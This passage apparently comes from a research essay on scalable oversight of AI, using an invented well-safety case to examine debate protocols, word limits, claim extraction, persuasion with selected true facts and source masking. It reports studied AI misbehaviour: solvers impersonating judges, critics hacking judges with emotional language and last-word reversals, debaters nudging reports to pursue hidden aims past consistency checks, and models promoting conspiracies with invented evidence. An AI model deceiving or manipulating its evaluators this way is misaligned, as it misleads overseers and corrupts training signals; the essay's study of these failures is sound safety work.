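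Most lists of standardised claims are high-bandwidth by this measure. Suppose a form for water safety has 20 possible subjects, 100 possible results, 50 records to cite and 5 levels of confidence. There are 20 × 100 × 50 × 5 = 500,000 ways to fill it in, far below 10⁸. But an official who reads six forms together could receive any of 500,000⁶ combinations, or about 10³⁴, which is beyond the number that worried Christiano. Almost all of them would be harmless, but the more combinations there are, the more a manipulator can search through to find a harmful one. To keep the number small, different people would have to read different forms.

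### What is lost when nobody sees the whole

Saunders points out that a lookup table could replace a low-bandwidth overseer, because someone could write down the overseer's response to every permitted message. Anyone who doubts that a huge team of lookup tables could do a task should therefore doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could do it.

Christiano accepts that some abilities will be lost. If no translator may read a whole French sentence, the translation gets worse, and after the task has been split enough times, the overseer may know no French and be able only to suggest a dictionary. He hopes that such an "impoverished overseer" could still learn to use outside knowledge safely, including human translators' knowledge. Saunders, by contrast, became more nervous about whether the approach would work, because people have implicit knowledge that they can use only when they see the whole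 task.

Some judgments do seem to hold up when split into smaller claims. Saunders quotes Christiano on a game in which two debaters argue about a picture that the judge cannot see. One says it shows a cat because the ears are pointed, then supports that by claiming that two lines meet at 60 degrees, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed the honest debater could win quite easily. A picture helps because every dispute comes down to a pixel the judge can check. The dispute over the well would come down partly to laboratory reports and partly to how much risk the town should accept, which no report can settle.

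Zhang and colleagues describe a less encouraging 2020 experiment by Saunders and others, in which each human judge saw one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Errors accumulate quickly across steps. If six independent checks are each right 95% of the time, six true claims all pass only 74% of the time.

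Zhang and colleagues calculate that several short checks are better than one long check only if each is enough easier to make up for the extra chances of error. In their example, a reviewer verifying the product of two matrices meets the error targets with five short randomised checks, but not by redoing the multiplication with the same total effort. They assumed the difficulty of each check and did not test the example with human reviewers.

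### Word limits in debate training

The best experimental evidence on short messages comes from debate training that Kenton and colleagues ran at Google DeepMind. One model learned both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, while the judge stayed fixed. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic soon won almost every case, which the researchers attribute to the judge's bias towards length. They then capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. Training was stable at all three limits.

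With the limits in place, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% for a solver trained without a critic. A solver rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. The comparison used four debate runs and three without a critic, and the researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate how certain the difference is. They put more weight on the fact that the debate runs kept their accuracy as training continued, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

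When trained without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, a failure that had little to do with length. These comments appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

These limits are far looser than Christiano's. At Saunders's rate for ordinary English, there are about 10⁴⁰ possible 50-word critiques, and the solver's answer had no limit. The limits seem to have worked by preventing one exploit, length, but they did not prevent others. At 150 words, critics used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate, though the solver's accuracy did not drop. At every limit, critics learned to quibble over ambiguous wording in the problems.

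According to Kenton and colleagues, the limits also keep critics from explaining subtle errors in enough depth, even when a longer explanation could plausibly help the judge. They call for protocols that allow fuller arguments without leaving the judge open to exploitation.

They also tested something close to standardised claims, without a critic. The solver had to write its answer as numbered steps of limited length, so that the judge could check one small piece at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than with free-form answers and then fell faster. The researchers speculate that the format took capacity away from the mathematics. If they are right, it would be better to have an extractor impose the format after the author model has finished than to train the author model to write in it. They did not test this.

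In the concurrent paper *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) had a proposer solve competition mathematics problems and a critic attack the solutions before a much smaller judge. The proposer's accuracy rose during training. With the small judge, its final accuracy was higher than that of a model trained without a critic and lower than that of one rewarded for correct answers. But the judge became worse because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

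The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong emotional language, without a real objection. In a longer version of the debate, it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then declared it wrong in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. This is judge hacking, which means exploiting an evaluator's errors to win its approval instead of doing better work. Wells and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the debate's rules, which always rewarded the critic for getting a solution rejected and gave it the last word. They suggest penalising critics for objections the proposer can show to be spurious, or having both sides submit final statements at once.

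Their plots come from a single training run per set-up, and the two projects differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the word limit. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and stronger models. Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens per turn (very roughly 500 to 600 words), well above the longest limit Kenton and colleagues tried. This difference fits the idea that only tight limits help, but does not establish it.

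A claim form with a field for evidence might have exposed the critiques that named no specific error. A critic who wrote only that a solution "fails to meet the standard of a complete proof" would have to leave that field blank unless it could name a faulty step. Critics would probably learn to fill the field with errors that don't exist, but a checker could at least test those claims.

Researchers dispute whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues found that using critics not trained alongside the solver gave results similar to or worse than using no critic. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, approximated training by generating up to 20 answers and keeping the one that did best with the judge. This lowered accuracy on ten programming problems, but adding a critic removed the effect. Optimising the critic as well brought only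 small, statistically insignificant gains.

### How extraction changes a claim

All of this assumes that the short version means the same as the long one. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 AI summaries with the scientific texts they summarised. They looked for three kinds of broadening, which are easy to see in the case of the well:

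| Change | Original | Broader version |
|---|---|---|
| Number removed | Three samples were clean | Samples were clean |
| Past tense made present | Three samples were clean | The water is clean |
| Finding made into advice | Three samples were clean | The town should reopen the well |

The odds that a text contained such a conclusion were about twice as high for AI summaries of abstracts as for the abstracts themselves, and nearly five times as high for AI summaries of full medical articles as for experts' summaries of the same articles. Results varied widely by model. Claude models broadened conclusions least, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, while Llama 3.3 broadened them very often.

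Telling ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies made it overgeneralise more when summarising medical abstracts. Of 100 abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of the summaries produced by a simple request and 80 of those produced when the prompt also told the model to avoid inaccuracies. Setting the models to their least random output reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

The test is strict, since a change of tense alone counts as broadening, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader conclusions were justified. The models date from early 2025 or before. More reassuringly, *SciZoom* (2026) reports that more than 89% of very short AI summaries of machine-learning papers followed from the longer ones, and that fewer than 0.4% contradicted them. But a claim that drops a condition usually goes further than its source without contradicting it, so it would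 fall among the remaining tenth or so.

The extracted claim can also depend on which part of a paper the extractor reads. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), one language model usually judged a paper's main result to be stronger from the abstract than from the discussion. An AI evaluator may then compound the error. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), language models rated scientific conclusions, including unquantified ones such as "the water is clean", more highly than laypeople and experts did.

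Newer models can err in the other direction. In October 2026, Liao, Huang and colleagues had 12 models rewrite 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT (*Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, 2026). Another model listed the claims in each original and recorded whether the rewrite kept, strengthened, weakened, scoped (limited to the tested settings), retracted or dropped each one.

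How much the models changed claims depended on the request. When asked to make a paragraph hold up under peer review, GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the authors' claims and retracted 7.9%. No other model retracted more than 1%. Asking for scientific accuracy had a similar effect on GPT-6 Astra. When six of the models were asked only to polish, they weakened or narrowed between 3% and 11% of the claims and retracted almost none. An extraction prompt should probably ask for a plain restatement and avoid mentioning accuracy or reviewers.

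Some of GPT-6 Astra's changes were improvements. Two PhD students read the full papers and checked 58 claims from rewrites the model produced when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. They agreed that it had changed 48 of them, and that 28 of these changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. Every change to a claim that both students considered overstated or contradicted was warranted.

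An extractor, though, should pass on the author's errors unchanged and leave the checker to mark them, even when a correction would be accurate. If Model K overstates its case and the extractor corrects the claim without flagging the change, the official approves a claim that Model K never made. If her approval is then used as a training signal, it would reward the overstatement.

AI checkers cannot yet dependably judge whether evidence supports a claim. Liao and colleagues gave one a sheet of evidence extracted from each paper, containing the results without the authors' interpretations, and asked whether it supported each claim. Two students who saw the same sheets confirmed nine of the 12 claims that the checker had labelled supported, but none of the 12 that it had labelled overstated or contradicted. The researchers drew no conclusions from its labels. It is also uncertain how well AI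 can track changes to claims. Two other models agreed with the main tracker on 73% and 81% of its classifications. Of the 58 claims checked against the full papers, the tracker had marked 46 as retracted, but the two students who read those papers agreed on only 18 retractions.

### When the extractor needs oversight too

An AI extractor decides what the evaluator sees, and the evaluator cannot easily notice its errors without reading the original. The extractor also reads the full output, so a manipulative passage that might have swayed the evaluator can influence the extractor instead. Christiano's scheme avoids this because no single reader in it sees the whole input, whereas ordinary extraction only moves that exposure to an earlier stage.

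The comments impersonating the judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment are a good test case for extraction. The prompt in *One Token Away from Collapse* tells the extractor to omit framing and meta-commentary, so an extractor that follows the prompt would delete them. But it might instead treat them as instructions, particularly if it is the same model as the judge.

Developers should also avoid rewarding the extractor for the evaluator's approval, because that would train it to persuade. Instructing it to be faithful would do little to prevent this. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to act as "honest brokers" and confirm correct solutions, and told others to present the strongest case against every solution. After training, both behaved the same way because they had the same reward. Even if the extractor is frozen, an author trained against it could learn to exploit its errors.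 For example, if the extractor tends to drop conditions buried in long sentences, an author rewarded for the evaluator's approval could learn to put its conditions there. Its original output would still look candid, but the evaluator would see claims that look certain because the conditions are missing.

If the extractor copies word for word, a program can confirm that every line on the list appears in the original, which removes part of the need for trust. If it rephrases, someone has to compare some of its lines with their sources, but not all of them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser checking a conference schedule. If the schedule violates at least one of *J* requirements and the organiser checks one at random, the chance of finding a violation is at least 1/*J*, whatever the schedule's author argues.

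The same reasoning applies to a list of claims. If the extractor has altered one line in 20 and an auditor compares five random lines with the original, the chance of catching the change is 25%. Over ten such lists, the chance of catching at least one change is 94%, if the extractor cannot predict which lines will be checked and the auditor makes no mistakes. Each comparison involves one claim and one passage, so separate auditors could do the work without any of them reading the whole argument. They would miss any claim that the extractor had dropped, because it would not be on the list. To catch omissions, auditors also have to pick random passages from the original and look for them on the list.

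## Persuasion with selected facts after rhetoric is removed

If every restriction described so far works, the official judging the Mill Lane well gets a short list of claims with no author, no boasting and no plea for the 400 families, and an auditor confirms that the list matches the original. But Model K still chose which facts went into the original. Experiments on AI persuasion suggest that much of an argument's persuasive effect, perhaps most of it, comes from the facts it includes.

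### How much of the effect comes from facts

In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. They had 19 language models argue for set positions on 707 political issues, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

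Each model received one of eight instructions. The basic one was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others named a technique, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values, and one was to use facts and evidence. The basic instruction moved people by 8.34 points and the instruction to use facts moved them by 10.60, which is 27% more. The next-best technique beat the basic instruction by 1.37 points, and some techniques, including appealing to moral values, did worse than the basic instruction.

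The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions, and 75% among models whose developers did the final training. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. These are only associations, and the number of claims may be a proxy for some other cause, since an instruction to use facts also changes how a model organises its case.

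The more persuasive settings also tended to be less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. In the settings that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated to be the most persuasive, models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average across conversations was 5.6 claims. If a checker removed every inaccurate claim from the most persuasive settings, about 15 per conversation would remain, nearly three times the total in an average conversation.

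Removing the false claims might not weaken the case much, because they seemed only about as persuasive as true ones. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not help predict persuasion once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims.

The models were more persuasive in conversation, an advantage they would not have over an evaluator reading a finished text. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it wrote, and talking with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A short message therefore kept roughly 70% of the conversation's effect for GPT-4o and 66% for GPT-4.5.

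Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested the AI's manner more directly by removing one feature at a time. In their first experiment, 1,290 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed, and a language model restated it in one sentence. The participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100, talked with GPT-4, which argued against the theory, and then rated the sentence again.

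| What the researchers changed | Fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| Told the AI to inform and not to persuade | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to be as short as possible while still persuasive | 13.8 |
| Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

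Only the last change made a clear difference, cutting the effect by about two-thirds. The abstract of an earlier version, *Just the facts*, reported no effect without counterevidence, but the later analysis found a small one.

The second and third rows come closest to neutral rewriting. Under both instructions, the model dropped much of its friendliness and its appeals to common ground but kept most of its evidence. The short version cut the length of a conversation from 1,226 words to 588 and the number of factual claims from 26.2 to 17.7. Trust in the source wasn't essential either. In a pooled analysis, people with below-average trust in AI still lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than a control group did, which fits the earlier finding that labelling the AI as a human expert made no significant difference.

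The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 to 7 points or more, which is over half of the whole effect. The manner of presentation could therefore change the effect by several points without being detected. The instruction to avoid evidence removed specific facts, citations and reasoned argument together, so the result does not separate the effect of facts from that of logic. The models in these studies also wrote plainly from the start, so the studies did not measure how persuasive a florid argument remains once it is reduced to bare claims.

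In a second experiment with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, a conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, a single tailored message by 11.8, and a chat about an unrelated topic by 1.4.

The method comes from a 2024 paper in *Science* by the same three researchers. That paper's original figures should be used with care because, according to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers applied their screening criteria inconsistently and an error in merging code added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's correction archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, updated in September 2026, gives 2,044 people in the primary analyses and a fall in belief of about 20%, which leaves the headline result unchanged. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy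 theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced that result in two experiments.

People who change their minds when they see good counterevidence are doing what an evaluator should do. These results are worrying only if the same method also works when someone picks facts to support a false conclusion.

### Four findings out of ten

In an invented example, the town's records hold ten true findings about the Mill Lane well. Four favour reopening it, including the clean samples and the sealed casing. Six count against reopening it, including that the samples all came from one dry week and that the March contamination followed heavy rain. Each finding is twice as likely to turn up if the conclusion it favours is true than if it is false, and the findings are otherwise independent. The official starts out 50% confident that the well should be reopened.

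Model K reports only the four favourable findings. If the official treats them as the whole record, each one doubles the odds that the well is safe, giving 2⁴ = 16 to 1, or 94%. The other six each halve the odds, so all ten findings give 2⁴/2⁶, or 1 to 4, which is 20%. Every claim she reads is true, and a checker would mark each one as supported.

A more careful official would take the selection into account. Suppose she knows that ten findings exist and that Model K always shows four favourable ones if it can. The record would contain at least four favourable findings 98% of the time if the well were safe and 44% of the time if it were not, so the odds that it is safe are only about 2.2 to 1.

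| What the official does | Her estimate that the well is safe |
|---|---|
| Reads the four findings as if they were the whole record | 94% |
| Reads the four findings, knowing that an advocate picked them from ten | 69% |
| Reads all ten findings | 20% |

She can make the middle calculation only if she knows that an advocate chose the facts. She would have known this from the label naming Model K as the utility's adviser. A plain list with no author looks more like a neutral summary, so hiding the source and removing the rhetoric can make the selection harder to notice.

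People respond to facts chosen to mislead. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had a language model argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. With its ordinary safeguards and permission to lie, GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.9 points when it argued against one.

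The researchers then told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of plainly false claims in its case for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and that case raised belief by 4.55 points, less than before. Its case against the theories worked about as well as before. Restricting a system to true claims therefore helps a good deal, at least with theories that are mostly false.

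However, the 4.55 points understate how persuasive selected truths can be. In about 15% of the conversations, the model did not really argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it as it laid out accurate information. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as when it was free to lie. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues call this paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. They distinguish the local truth of each claim from the global truth of the conclusion that the claims together support. A list of standardised claims makes local truth easier to check but barely helps with checking global truth.

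In another experiment, GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was told to promote it. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points, though these models were also allowed to invent evidence and often did.

A checker could use a label for this problem. The prompt in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) instructs an AI judge to answer "conflicting" if a claim is literally true but leaves out context that would change the impression it gives. The paper's subtitle reports that AI judges under-use verdicts that favour neither side, such as this one. The label also works only if the judge has the missing context. A checker that compares "all three samples were clean" with the laboratory reports has no reason to open the rainfall log.

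The order of arguments and the precision of numbers survive rewriting, as does the selection of facts. *JANUS* (2026), a benchmark of AI communication that is factual but misleading, cites earlier research showing that order and precision affect how important arguments and numbers seem. A program can shuffle the claims and round the figures in the same way for every output, but it cannot restore a finding that the author never mentioned.

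### Winning honestly with another aim

Selected facts can also lead the judge to the correct verdict while misleading them about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater also aims to make the judge believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can prove that the bridge is unsafe using evidence that also suggests poor maintenance. The judge then reaches the right verdict but also comes to believe that poor maintenance was the cause, which nobody has debated.

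Holland and colleagues call winning the debate the task objective, and anything else a debater pursues through its messages the latent objective. If Φ is how well the debater does on the first and Ψ how well it does on the second, it tries to maximise

Φ + λΨ

while keeping Φ above some acceptable level. The number λ sets how much the second aim matters to it. If only one argument could win, the debater would have no choice to exploit. Usually many arguments would win, and it can pick whichever serves the latent objective best.

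Their appendix has an example that adapts easily to the bridge. An inspector asks an AI system to name any one faulty bolt. Three-quarters of the faulty bolts are on one side, north or south, and the inspector doesn't know which. A system that names a faulty bolt at random is always right, and the bolt it names is on the worse side three times out of four, so its answer also hints at which side is worse. The system can strengthen that hint by choosing which side to search first, while still naming only faulty bolts.

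The main result concerns a formal debate in which a long computation replaces the argument. One debater reports, step by step, the probability that the next digit is a 1. The opponent can challenge any report, and the judge then tests that step by sampling. Sampling is never exact, so the judge has to tolerate small errors. A debater can exploit this tolerance by shifting every report slightly up if a hidden fact is true and slightly down if it is false, so that the record the judge sees weakly indicates whether the fact is true.

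Let Δ be the size of the nudge, *T* the number of steps, and *d* a number that grows with the computation's sensitivity to small errors and is at least 150. If Δ is below 1/(16*d*), the debater wins about as often as it would without nudging, but the information about the hidden fact in the record still grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, until there is nothing left to reveal. Larger nudges reveal more, but an honest opponent starts to catch them and the debater starts to lose, so winning and revealing the fact conflict only above a certain nudge size.

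The free nudges are tiny. With *d* = 150 the limit is 1/2,400, and Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. That many steps is less unrealistic than it sounds for a computation, because each step is a single binary digit, but it has no obvious counterpart in a debate of a few paragraphs. A debater who chooses among whole pieces of evidence has much more freedom at each step, and the theorem doesn't measure that freedom. Holland and colleagues' result is purely theoretical, with no experiments on language models or human judges. It proves that correct verdicts can coexist with this kind of influence, but gives no estimate of how common or strong the influence is.

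They also propose a consistency check, which lets the opponent challenge a pattern over the last *N* steps as well as a single report. The judge averages the differences between the debater's reports and reference estimates of the true probabilities, and rules against the debater if the average is at least 1/(4*d*√*N*) in either direction. Honest errors tend to cancel out in this average, so it can reveal a small bias that consistently favors one direction.

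With this check, a debater who nudges every report by at least 1/(*d*√*N*), where *N* is the window length in steps, wins at most 1 time in 150, while one who reports honestly wins at least 3 times in 5. This threshold is lower than the old limit of 1/(16*d*) only if the window is longer than 256 steps. With a window of 10,000 steps, the check catches nudges about one-sixth the size of the old limit.

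The judge has to do more work for the check as the window grows, which is a drawback for a method meant to reduce the burden on a weak judge. Holland and colleagues say that the check limits only the strategy they studied. A debater that alternated its nudges in a prearranged pattern, for instance, could keep the average near zero. The check also requires a right answer to compare each report with. In the bridge debate, every piece of evidence about maintenance may be accurate, but there is no right answer for how much of the evidence should have been about maintenance.

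### When an opponent can supply the missing facts

Debate is supposed to counter selective evidence by giving an opponent a reason to present the rest. At Mill Lane, an opponent who listed the six findings against reopening would bring the official's estimate from 94% back down to 20%.

The conspiracy experiments give this reply some support. After GPT-4o had argued for a theory, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 15.4 points, to slightly below its starting level. But the correction came immediately, from a system that had information on which claims were false, and participants had just learned not to trust the first conversation. An opponent in a debate has none of these advantages. If the first side's claims are all true, the opponent also has no false claims to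 rebut and must find the facts that the first side left out.

An opponent may not be able to supply the missing facts. If only the utility's system can read the rainfall log, no opponent will mention the dry week. Two copies of the same model with the same documents will also have the same gaps. An opponent can still ask what the other side left out, but the judge then has to decide how suspicious to be if the question goes unanswered.

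Equal space can also distort the record. If the rules allow each side four claims, the official sees four findings for reopening and four against, and goes back to 50%, although the full record justifies 20%. Tight word limits kept critics in debate training from winning by length, but they cause the same distortion when the evidence is lopsided. Without the limits, a side might again win by length. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with more claims were more persuasive, but those conversations were one-sided, so it is uncertain whether volume would still win against an opponent.

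In other cases the opponent knows the missing fact but has no reason to mention it. Suppose the bridge was damaged by a design flaw rather than neglected maintenance. The debater arguing that the bridge is safe won't bring up the flaw, because that would help prove it unsafe. The debater arguing that it is unsafe has its own reasons to talk about maintenance. The judge never hears about the flaw, even though the two sides are competing over the verdict.

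Advocates may also leave out facts that favour neither of the two answers. If the cheapest solution for Mill Lane is a pipe from the next town, an advocate for reopening the well and an advocate for keeping it closed may both fail to mention it.

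## Useful evidence that masking removes, and ways to restore it

No change to the masking rules would have told the official about the dry week at Mill Lane, because Model K never mentioned it. But the restrictions removed other information, some of which would have helped her. Source masking removed the utility's name and Model K's record. Neutral rewriting and the list of claims removed signs of how sure the author was and how coherent the argument was. An evaluator can recover some of this evidence without the pressure that came with it.

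### Record, interests and responsibility

As the earlier two-signal example showed, hiding a record such as Model K's makes an evaluator less accurate if the record is a better guide than the evaluator's own reading of the argument.

The label also identified Model K as the water utility's adviser. A utility that has to supply 400 families with bottled water may want to reopen its well for reasons unrelated to safety. An official who knows this can ask whether anyone else has tested the water. The American Economic Association gave up double-blind review partly because hiding authors' names made it harder for reviewers to spot conflicts of interest.

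Evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. An AI judge may be a copy of one of the systems it compares, or come from the same developer, and nobody will notice the conflict if masking hides the judge's identity as well as the systems'.

Masking also makes it harder for users to hold a model accountable for its advice. In training, the developer still knows which model wrote each output and can reward or penalize the right one. But if Model K misleads the official in March and advises her again in June with its name hidden, she cannot connect the two and has no reason to check the June advice more carefully.

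### Five opinions, or one opinion five times

Source masking can also hide whether several arguments come from one system. Suppose the official hears from five anonymous AI judges, each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

If the judges are copies that share every error, the majority is right only 70% of the time, because the official has in effect consulted one judge.

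A split vote would show her that the judges are not perfect copies, but a unanimous vote is harder to interpret. Suppose yes and no were equally likely before the vote.

| What the official knows about five judges who all agree | Chance that they are right |
|---|---|
| Their errors are independent | 98.6% |
| They are copies that share every error | 70% |
| Either is equally likely | 74% |

The last figure is low because copies always agree, while five independent judges all agree only 17% of the time. Seeing all five agree therefore raises the chance that they are copies from 50% to 85%. An evaluator who assumes the judges are independent will be most overconfident when they all agree.

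Real systems usually share some errors but not all. Two independent systems that are each right 70% of the time would both be wrong on 9% of questions, and when they agreed they would be right 84% of the time. If they were instead both wrong on 25% of questions, they would be right only 72% of the time when they agreed. A developer can measure this overlap on questions with known answers, but an evaluator who sees only the masked outputs cannot.

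Experiments suggest that extra copies add little. Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two consultants instead of one on programming problems, to match the computation that debate uses. The judge still did worse than with debate, and the researchers concluded that the second consultant added more advocacy but no independent check.

Carro and colleagues found that panels of seven AI judges were not significantly more accurate than panels of three under any procedure they tried. Discussion among seven judges drawn from five different models raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 held a discussion, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be due to chance. The researchers instructed about half of the judges to hold a false general belief, which kept accuracy near 50%. They also gave the mixed panels varied demographic personas, so the choice of models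 may not explain the whole difference.

### A doctor with no extra knowledge

Choi and colleagues tested whether masking stops AI agents from learning from an expert. They prompted Qwen-7B agents to take different roles, including a doctor and a general assistant, and had them debate professional medicine questions. For each agent, they measured how often others who disagreed with it adopted its answer.

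| Role of the other agent | Adopted its answer, labels shown | Adopted its answer, labels hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 52.2% | 34.8% |
| Assistant | 64.3% | 42.9% |

Masking cut both rates by 33.3%. Choi and colleagues conclude that, in this set-up, it did not meaningfully impair the agents' ability to use an expert. But there was no real expertise to hide. The two roles were about equally accurate, at roughly 80%, since telling a model that it is a doctor does not give it medical knowledge that its copies lack.

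The samples may also have been very small. The four rates match 12 and 8 cases out of 23, and 9 and 6 out of 14. If those were the actual counts, the two one-third drops come from a total of seven changed answers.

Choi and colleagues call for tests with larger and more realistic gaps in expertise. Suppose the doctor were right 95% of the time and the other agents 60%. By the earlier formula, the same fall in deference to the doctor would lower the others' accuracy by about 6 percentage points. A test could create such a gap by giving only one agent access to a medical textbook.

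### When persuasiveness is evidence

In a debate, the true side may be easier to argue for, in which case the more persuasive argument is more likely to be right. Neutral rewriting, which treats persuasiveness mainly as a source of error, can remove this evidence.

The best-known support comes from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024). *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* used the short-story format described earlier, in which judges chose between two answers and quotations were certified. To make a debater more persuasive, the researchers had it write up to 16 versions of each argument, and a model that had not read the story picked the one most likely to convince the judge. This method, called best-of-N sampling, needs no answer key.

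| Help the judge received | AI judges, correct | Human judges, correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. To explain this, Khan and colleagues gave each debater two Elo ratings, the kind that chess players have, one for arguing the correct answer and one for arguing the incorrect answer. When two copies of the same debater meet, the chance that the judge picks the correct answer is

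1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

where the gap is the correct-side rating minus the incorrect-side rating. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 100 gives 64%, and a gap of 200 gives 76%. As debaters became more persuasive, their correct-side ratings pulled further ahead. Consultants showed the opposite pattern, becoming relatively better at arguing for wrong answers. The researchers suggest that models trained to be honest already argued well for the truth and so had more to gain on the other side.

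Neutral rewriting could therefore lower accuracy in a debate and raise it in consultancy. The size of the effect depends on whether the correct side's advantage comes from its wording or its evidence. Khan and colleagues did not test this by rewriting transcripts, but their error analysis suggests that the advantage comes from evidence. When human judges got a debate wrong, the usual reason was a weak argument from the correct side, often because it had chosen poor quotations. Neutral rewriting and conversion to standardised claims both preserve quotations.

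The result also depended on the set-up. The debaters' only advantage over the judges was that they had read the story, and the models had all been trained in ways that encourage honesty. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without certified quotations a debater could invent a story in which its answer was right.

Later results are mixed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested AI judges on claims about COVID-19 and the climate. Consultants who argued for the correct answer raised accuracy, and confidently wrong ones lowered it sharply. Debate produced smaller gains but was less risky. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) used a different protocol, with best-of-N sampling from up to four versions of each argument, and found little or no gain in judge accuracy. In some cases the debaters' helpful moves improved while their misleading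 moves got worse, so the effects offset each other.

More argument did not help much either. Elasky and colleagues found that almost all of debate's benefit came from the critic's opening statement. On the pairings where debate helped, also reading the rebuttals left judges' verdicts unchanged 94% to 99% of the time. Training may be different, since Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round of debate made up for using a weaker judge, which the solver would otherwise have exploited faster.

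Discussion between judges can also spread errors. In Carro and colleagues' three-judge panels of identical models, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one just 17.7% of the time. In panels of mixed models the figures were roughly reversed, at 18.7% and 25.8%. The effect of mixing models was statistically significant with seven judges but not with three.

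### Arguing for what the model believes

A debater may believe a false answer it was assigned, or disbelieve a true one. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's own belief affects how well it argues. They asked four models for their views on 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, five times each and again in different words, and kept the 145 on which every model gave the same answer after rewording. The models then debated one another, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

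All four models won more often when defending what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments without knowing who wrote them or what the author believed, it preferred those that contradicted the author's belief. It rated them clearer and more relevant, and they tended to include more evidence and examples. Carro and colleagues speculate that arguing against a belief takes more effort and produces more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people, but they doubt how far the comparison holds.

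An evaluator who picks the more convincing side may favour sincere arguments, while one who scores the quality of each argument may favour insincere ones. Neutral rewriting would reduce the differences in clarity between the two kinds of argument, but not the differences in evidence.

The judge's own opinions are a simpler explanation for the debate results. It picked the same side of a given question in about 78% to 86% of trials, whoever was arguing, so its opinions probably decided many of the debates. If it shared the debaters' moral views, they would win more often when arguing for what they believed, even if sincerity gave them no advantage. The questions had no right answers, so the study cannot show whether the debaters' belief in their positions made the verdicts more accurate.

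A developer who thinks a model's belief is useful evidence can record it directly by asking the model the question several times before assigning it a side. The model should not know who will judge the debate, because the models in this experiment often switched sides to suit the judge when they were told about the judge's personality. Recording a belief only works when the model has a stable view, and on about half of the original questions, at least one model did not.

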